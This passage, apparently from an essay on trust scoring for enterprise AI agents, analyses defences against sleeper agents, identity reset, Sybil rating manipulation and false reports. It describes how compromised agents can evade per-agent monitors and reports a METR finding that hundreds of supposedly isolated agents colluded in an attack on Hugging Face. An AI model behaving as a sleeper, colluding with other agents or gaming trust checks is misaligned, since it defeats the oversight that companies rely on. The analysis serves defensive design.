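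To test the design, Nipu and colleagues simulated a sleeper agent. For 80 steps, it passed the checks in every dimension about 90 percent of the time. Its epistemic success rate then dropped to 30 percent, while its behavioural rate stayed at 93 percent. The system revoked the agent's high-risk capability when the combined score fell below 0.55, which took 3.1 steps on average over 400 runs. A rule based only on behavioural trust would never have revoked it.

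That speed probably depended on the agent's starting score. With the paper's settings, and counts that begin at 1, three steps at the lower success rate reduce average epistemic trust only from about 0.75 to 0.68. This can lower the combined score by about 10 percent at most if the other dimensions and the weights stay the same. To cross 0.55 so quickly, the score must have been roughly 0.61 or less while the agent was still healthy. An honest agent with a score that low could also lose its capability after a few unlucky checks, and Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

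The simulation drew successes and failures at random instead of running a language model. This relies on the assumption that every dimension has a check whose results contain real information about it, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. If the epistemic check compares the account number on an invoice with the supplier register, it can catch the white-text attack. But if the attacker has already changed the register, the check passes, epistemic trust stays high and the agent keeps its permission. The mathematical proof that a low score in an essential dimension will block risky capabilities can't guarantee that a compromise will produce a low score.

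### Gradual change

A baseline that learns from recent behaviour can absorb a slow change without raising an alarm. If an agent reads 1 percent more supplier records each working day, no day looks unusual compared with the one before, but after 250 working days the agent is reading twelve times as many. The growth may be innocent, because the company may have more suppliers.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code or behaviour that drifts from one topic to another. A trust record, like a baseline, therefore goes out of date when the agent's task or model changes.

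The company can keep a second baseline that doesn't learn and that only a person can update. If an alarm goes off when the agent reads twice as many records as this fixed baseline, growth of 1 percent a day triggers a review after 70 working days. Legitimate growth triggers the same review, but one review every three months or so is a modest amount of work. The fixed baseline detects slow change much later than sudden change, so the company still needs an absolute limit on how much data the agent may read.

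### Starting again under a new name

An agent's bad record is useful only if the agent can't discard it. Economists studied this problem when online markets were new. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) model a large group of players who meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's past actions, but anyone can take a new name for free.

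If names were permanent, players could punish those who had just cheated, and almost everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer to avoid punishment. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick show that distrust of newcomers can sustain cooperation. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to gain established status. These *dues* make it unprofitable to cheat and start again. If a fraction $\alpha$ of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round is close to

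$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

when the group is large and mistakes are rare. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. They also prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better. Honest newcomers have to bear some cost, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out honest people with less money. Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't already obtained one, and a cryptographic technique prevents the intermediary from learning which name she uses.

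The problem is easier for a company with its own agents, because it controls who can register them and doesn't need to keep their owners anonymous. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends linking every agent to its human and corporate owners, including agents that other agents create. The company can then carry a bad record over to any new agent from the same owner.

DynaTrust starts each agent with a trust score of 1.0, so a new identity has a better score than any agent with a violation. This may be reasonable when the system itself replaces a corrupted agent. But if the fault lies in the model or a tool rather than the memory, the replacement has the same fault and a clean record. An agent that can obtain a new identity for itself should start with no more permissions than a restricted agent has.

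Dues deter only someone who cares about future access. That may include the owner of a dishonest agent, but an attacker who hijacks an honest agent loses nothing when its reputation collapses.

### Many ordinary records

One party can also use many identities at once, which is called a *Sybil attack*. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent registers many others that vouch for each other, and a company checking their reputation mistakes them for independent customers. The paper recommends tying each agent to a human principal in a way others can see, and using statistics to find clusters of related identities.

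Removing suspicious ratings may not make a score more accurate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings in ERC-8004, a decentralised system for AI agents. After the researchers removed feedback that appeared to come from Sybil identities, the main effect was that many agents had no rating left.

Another approach gives weight only to ratings connected to parties the buyer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) follows payment links outwards from a buyer's existing network. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard similarity-based method. But an honest new seller may have no links to the buyer's network, so it faces much the same distrust as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers.

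Several agents can cause harm together without any of them having an alarming score. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and healthy ones open an unfamiliar folder on 2 percent of days, so about 20 do so on a normal day. If 60 do so on the same day, each agent's own risk rises only to about 2 percent, but the total is nine standard deviations above average if the agents behave independently. The company should investigate the group, although an annual audit could produce the same count. Limits on the totals for each owner, payment account and database also help, because they restrict the combined harm whether or not anyone proves that the agents are coordinating.

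In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A monitor that scored each agent separately could miss such coordination, though METR's findings don't show that every agent would have looked ordinary by itself.

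### False evidence against an honest agent

An attacker who can't raise a bad agent's score may still be able to lower a good agent's score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* uses the term *bad-mouthing* for unfair negative reports aimed at competitors. In the accounts-payable department, a hijacked matching agent might falsely report the payment agent, and the loop would then shut out the payment agent even though it is healthy.

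Defences against sleepers make false reports more effective against honest agents. A heavy penalty for each failure lets the system stop a sleeper sooner, but it also means that fewer false reports are needed to stop an honest agent. A combined score that stays close to the weakest dimension has the same problem, because false evidence about that one dimension can lower the whole score.

The risk calculation should therefore allow for false reports. Suppose another agent reports half of all compromised agents, but only 0.1 percent of healthy ones. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the risk from 0.1 to 33 percent. If someone also files false reports against 5 percent of healthy agents, the ratio drops to about 10, and the same report raises the risk to only 1 percent.

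A company can limit the damage by acting mainly on records that the accuser can't write, such as the gateway's log of what the payment agent requested. It can also count repeated reports from one source only once, since the study of ERC-8004 found reviewers who gained extra influence by rating the same agent repeatedly. When nothing else supports a serious report, a temporary payment limit or a phone call is safer than revocation, because the company can reverse it.

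If a reporter loses trust for reports that nobody can confirm, as well as for false ones, agents and people may stop reporting real problems. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting it in return. The company scoring the agents should penalise only reports that other records contradict.

### What a good record should earn

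These problems strengthen the case for using a score only to restrict an agent's access, at least for actions that could cause great harm. When a good record unlocks more access, attackers have more reason to build one up or take over an agent that already has one.

But an agent that can never earn new permissions may not be worth using. In the DynaTrust tests, agents completed 84.9 percent of harmless tasks when an occasional alarm was tolerated, but only 66.5 percent under a zero-tolerance rule. This shows the value of some tolerance, though the test didn't give agents new permissions as their records improved. The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model also show that permanent suspicion burdens honest participants.

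I think both arguments are right, but about different actions. Suppose a clerk checks every payment by a new accounts-payable agent, at $2 each. After several months without errors, the company stops checking payments of up to $2,500. If nearly all of the agent's 60 daily invoices are below that amount, this saves almost $30,000 over 250 working days. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the agent turns bad during the year, and a fixed daily limit on payments to new accounts stops it after $7,500, the expected loss is $375.

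For the $50,000 machinery payments, however, the $2 phone call is worth making under the cost rule even if a long clean record lowers the estimated risk to 0.01 percent.

An agent with a good record can therefore face fewer checks on small, frequent actions, where fixed limits cap the loss and each correct payment adds evidence. A good record shouldn't remove the phone call before a large payment, even if the agent has to wait until morning for a clerk. When waiting would cause serious harm, as with an agent that blocks stolen bank cards, the company can approve in advance a narrow emergency permission that doesn't depend on the score.
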